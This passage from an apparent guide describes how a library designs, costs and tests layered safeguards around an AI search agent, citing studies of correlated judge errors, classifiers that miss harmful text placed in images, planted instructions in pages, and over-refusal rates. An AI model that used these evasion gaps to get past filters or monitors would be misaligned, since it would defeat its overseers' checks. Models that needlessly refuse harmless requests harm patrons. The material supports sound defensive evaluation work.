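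This is a good reason to pair a model with a fixed rule, but the rule also has to suit the task. The patterns didn't cover cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection about those systems. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, patterns and judges missed many of the same ones. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knew the patterns could write a harmful action that matched none of them.

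Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap on an ordinary language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

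*SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety framework, lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as reasons different products fail together. If one classifier does both the query check and the output check, the two checks share all four. Buyers can't always see what products share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

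Some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

Missing context can also make unrelated safeguards fail together. When a patron asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the model, the query check and the output check all lack information about the patron's purpose, even if they come from different vendors and use different methods.

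Overblocking can be worse than the formula predicts, because layers can interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small, old model and sent it 100 harmless prompts. When they ran the safeguards one at a time, 60 prompts were refused under at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that the model had answered when each safeguard ran alone. One safeguard added a safety instruction and another altered the prompt, which changed what the model and the other safeguards received. An operator therefore has to test the safeguards together.

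### Choosing a layer for each harm

An operator can choose safeguards one harm at a time:

1. Name the harm narrowly. "Unsafe content" is too broad, because a suicide method and a false claim about bleach need different treatment.
2. Ask what distinguishes the harmful case from the most similar harmless one, and which stage of the agent's run has that information.
3. At that stage, choose the narrowest action that prevents the harm.
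4. Add a second layer that relies on different information or a different method.

| Harm | What distinguishes it | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal images | The image itself | Block sites on child protection bodies' lists, in search and fetch | Keep images out of the agent's input and answers |
| Weapon instructions | Detailed, usable help, whatever the stated purpose | Refusal | Output check; restricted access to rare documents |
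| Self-harm content | Encouragement or methods; signs of risk in the patron's words | Crisis message; exclude pages that encourage or instruct | Output check for methods |
| Misleading pages | The publisher, and whether independent sources agree | Demote or exclude unreliable sources | Require a second source for health and safety claims |
| Unauthorised actions | What the patron agreed to | Fixed tool permissions | The patron's confirmation |

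A text filter can't serve as the second layer for images. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests to two text-only classifiers, which blocked 100 and 81 of them. When they put the same words in a picture, neither classifier blocked any. A third classifier that could read images blocked 99 in either form. The library's agent writes text, so its fetch tool can discard images. Patrons who follow a link still go through the library's existing web filter.

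Refusal is easiest to justify for weapon instructions, because almost nobody needs them from a library agent. But the choice of model greatly affects how many harmless requests are refused too. In *BioFirewall*'s full set of biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4% and 6.6%. Document controls can't replace refusal here, because a model may already know the facts. O'Brien and colleagues also showed that a model trained without such facts can still use them once a search supplies the page.

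Refusal is a poor first response to a query about self-harm, because the patron may be in distress. A crisis message and supportive pages do little harm if the software has misjudged the patron. The narrower output check can then look for self-harm methods, which are dangerous in any answer.

The second source for a health claim also has to be independent of the first. If five sites copied one false article, their errors are correlated, and an agent that counts them as five confirmations is worse off than one that read a single good page.

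### A full design for the library's agent

The agent searches the library's licensed articles and the open web. Publishers have vetted the licensed articles, so staff label them by subject but hide very few. For the web, the library uses a rented search tool with a short list of blocked sites and applies the same list to the fetch tool.

Before any search, the software checks the patron's own words for signs of suicide risk and shows a crisis message if it finds any. It also passes the patron's words to the query check, which would otherwise have only the agent's wording. The query check covers few subjects. When it flags a query, the software skips that search and notifies the agent, which then continues.

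The page check first looks for words associated with weapons, suicide methods and planted instructions, then sends matching pages to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used the same two-stage order for training data. The word search keeps most harmless pages away from the classifier but misses harmful pages that don't contain the listed words. The check excludes pages in those three groups and demotes unreliable ones. Because Nawal and colleagues found that a page classifier missed most harmful pages, the library shouldn't rely on this check to prevent harmful answers.

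When a patron pastes a link, the software fetches the page before it gives the model the patron's question. This order made most of the models Nawal and colleagues tested safer. Lookups in the patron's account run as a separate request, with no web access and none of the retrieved text.

As described earlier, the tools place holds only on the patron's own card, send email only to the address linked to that card, and require confirmation before each action. The agent can't run code. These rules follow the advice in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* to treat the model as untrusted and to use checks outside the model for every action.

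The library can't retrain a commercial model, so it chooses one by testing several with its own instructions and tools. It instructs the model to refuse detailed help with weapons or suicide methods and to answer other sensitive questions with safety information. For the cleaning products question, the agent lists the combinations to avoid, the symptoms of exposure and the phone number of a poison centre, but gives no quantities or advice on producing more gas. This answer helps the parent and the student, and gives a would-be poisoner little information beyond the warning on the bottle.

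An output check evaluates the draft together with the conversation, because an answer that looks harmless alone may complete a harmful exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this, and runs its more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged. The library can also block answers containing terms from a fixed list, whatever the classifier's result, so that two different methods cover the most serious subjects. When the check withholds an answer, the patron gets ordinary search results. The notices and appeals described in the previous section apply to every block.

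Adults and teenagers need different settings for a few parts:

| Part | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit results | Filter off unless the patron turns it on | Filter on, with exceptions for approved health publishers |
| Query check | Weapons | Weapons and pornography; rewrites self-harm slang in ordinary words |
| Self-harm pages | Excludes pages with methods | Also excludes pages that encourage self-harm or eating disorders |
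| Crisis message | Suicide risk | Also self-harm and eating disorders |
| Lifting a block | A button, except for illegal material and weapon or suicide methods | A request to a librarian, with a deadline for the reply |
| Tool permissions, refusal and output check | Same | Same |

The exception for health publishers matters because filters wrongly block sexual health pages so often, and teenagers may have nowhere else to look.

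### Expected harms and wrong blocks

This example shows how to estimate the design's performance. Its rates are assumptions, which a library should replace with its own measurements. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 100 are for seriously harmful help and 99,900 are legitimate. Of the legitimate requests, 2,000 retrieve a misleading page and 50 retrieve a page with planted instructions. Without safeguards, the agent would answer every harmful request, repeat a misleading page's false claim 40% of the time and follow planted instructions 4% of the time. Each request involves three searches and ten pages.

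| Safeguard | Assumed misses | Assumed wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% of harmful requests | 1% of legitimate requests |
| Output check | 20% of harmful answers | 0.5% of legitimate answers |
| Query check | Prevents no harmful answers, because the model can answer from memory | 0.1% of legitimate queries |
| Page check | 50% of misleading pages | 0.3% of legitimate pages |
| Tool permissions | 1% of unauthorised actions | None |

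The harmful answers depend on how much refusal and the output check overlap. If they fail independently, 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 harmful answers get through. If they miss the same requests, 20 do. With a correlation of 0.43, which is what Yang's figures for the two judges imply, the number is 100 × (0.04 + 0.43 × 0.16), or about 11. Here are the expected totals per 100,000 requests:

| Outcome | No safeguards | Full design |
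|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 11 (4 to 20) |
| Answers that repeat a false claim | 800 | 400 |
| Unauthorised actions | 2 | 0.02 |
| Legitimate requests declined or answers withheld | 0 | 1,494 if independent, 999 if the same cases |
| Legitimate requests that lose at least one search | 0 | 299 |
| Legitimate requests that lose at least one page | 0 | 2,957 |

The last row comes from 99,900 × (1 − 0.997¹⁰). If the page check wrongly removed 1% of pages for teenagers, 9.6% of their legitimate requests would lose at least one page, compared with 3.0% for adults.

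False claims are by far the most common harm in this example. A library that spent its whole budget on stopping misuse would have no page check, and would still repeat a false claim in 800 answers per 100,000 requests. But the rows shouldn't be added, because one usable set of weapon instructions could do more damage than all 800 false answers.

The table also helps the library decide whether to add or keep a layer. Suppose it adds another AI output check with the same 0.5% overblocking. If the check helps as little as Yang's third judge did, it reduces harmful answers from about 11 to 10 and blocks up to 492 more legitimate answers. That makes it not worth adding for most subjects, though it may be for weapons. The query check seems even less worthwhile, since by assumption it blocks the search for 299 requests and prevents no harmful answers. The library should keep it only if testing finds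 harmful answers that no other layer prevents.

If ten times as many requests were harmful, about 109 harmful answers would get through and the number of wrong blocks would hardly change. With the original figures, about 94% of the refusals and withheld answers are mistakes, so staff shouldn't treat a block as evidence against a patron.

A single error rate for each safeguard is also a simplification. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers against rules for Instagram, and their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A library should run the calculation separately for each harm it takes seriously.

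### The acceptance test

The library should write down its pass marks before anyone runs the test. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the product achieves. These are examples:

| What the test measures | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Overblocking in general | 2,300 real requests, drawn at random | Fewer than 2% wrongly declined or withheld |
| Overblocking on each sensitive subject | 300 real requests per subject | Fewer than 5% |
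| Underblocking | 500 harmful requests, five runs each | Fewer than 15% of runs give a harmful answer |
| Weapon instructions | 299 separate requests | No harmful answers |
| Unauthorised actions | 2,995 separate attacks | No successes |

**Overblocking.** Staff remove names from the sampled requests and run each one with the safeguards on and off. Reviewers then compare the answers and the pages behind them, without knowing which version is which. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, the library needs about

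*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

requests. For a rate near 1.5% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 2,270. Public safety benchmarks can't replace this sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two of them with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries.

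Testing for **underblocking** needs a separate set of requests, because a random sample of 2,300 would contain only two or three harmful ones under the assumptions above. The set should include blunt requests, coded words, projects split over several questions, and ordinary questions that lead to planted pages. The people who tune the filters shouldn't have access to it.

Each harmful request needs several runs, because a model can refuse once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. But a majority result can miss a rare dangerous answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) points out that with few runs, a prompt that fails occasionally looks the same as one that never does. A request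 that gets a harmful answer one time in ten has a 73% chance of getting none in three runs and a 12% chance of getting none in 20. The library should reserve the 20-run tests for its most serious subjects.

**Switching layers off.** The library then repeats both tests on a private copy of the agent, with one layer off at a time, and once with all of them off. When one layer is off, the rise in harmful answers measures how many it was preventing, and the fall in wrong blocks measures how many it was causing. A layer's score on its own can overstate what it adds to the others. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, the patterns' misses fell by 20%, but the three-judge combinations already caught all the newly blocked actions.

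Staff should also record which component stopped each request. Zhang and colleagues did this by searching the responses for the filter's exact message and counting the model's own refusals separately. With disguised harmful requests, the filter accounted for only 41% to 45% of refusals. That share can still overstate the filter's contribution, because the model might have refused some of those requests without it. The comparison with the filter off is therefore still necessary.

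Switching off one layer at a time can make two layers look useless when the library needs one of them. If both catch the same 50 requests, removing either one alone changes nothing. The library should remove one and repeat the whole test before it considers removing the other.

It also has to define what counts as stopping an action. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if those referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. Referring a midnight email to a librarian stops it only if the software holds the email until the librarian can review it in the morning.

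**Repeating the test.** The library should rerun the test every few months, and whenever the model, instructions, filters or search tool change. Some changes happen without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions but received Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the switch was visible only in the record of which model had answered, so the library should log that record for every request.

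Between tests, software can monitor a classifier's inputs for changes. One such method, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), detected 91.5% of the changes in its tests and raised false alarms in 5.6% of the comparison runs that had no change. An alarm is a reason to rerun the test early, because it doesn't show whether the safeguards have become worse.

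### How many tests a rare failure needs

The last two pass marks require no failures at all, and their sample sizes follow from a short calculation. Suppose an attack on the agent's tools succeeds with probability *p*:

1. The chance that one attack fails is 1 − *p*.
2. The chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, the library needs that chance to be at most 5%.
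4. Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed, but it doesn't prove that the true failure rate is above the limit. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 after one failure, the library needs to test about 4,740 attacks in total. It should decide beforehand whether to allow extra tests after a failure, because adding them until the result looks acceptable would make the result unreliable.

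The attacks also have to be independent, and reworded copies of one attack are not. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of tests in each family of similar ones and *r* is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 2,995 attacks are then worth about 1,576, which rules out a rate of roughly 1 in 525 instead of 1 in 1,000. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count.

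These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a new kind of attack may succeed more often. For very rare failures, Kaur concludes that developers should look for other evidence rather than build ever larger benchmarks. The library has such evidence for its email tool, because a programmer can read the rule that compares the recipient with the address on the patron's card and check that no other route can send email. Nobody can inspect a model's refusals in that way, so for weapon instructions the library has to rely on tests. It can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with fairly few tests, but it probably can't run enough to rule out 1 in 100,000.
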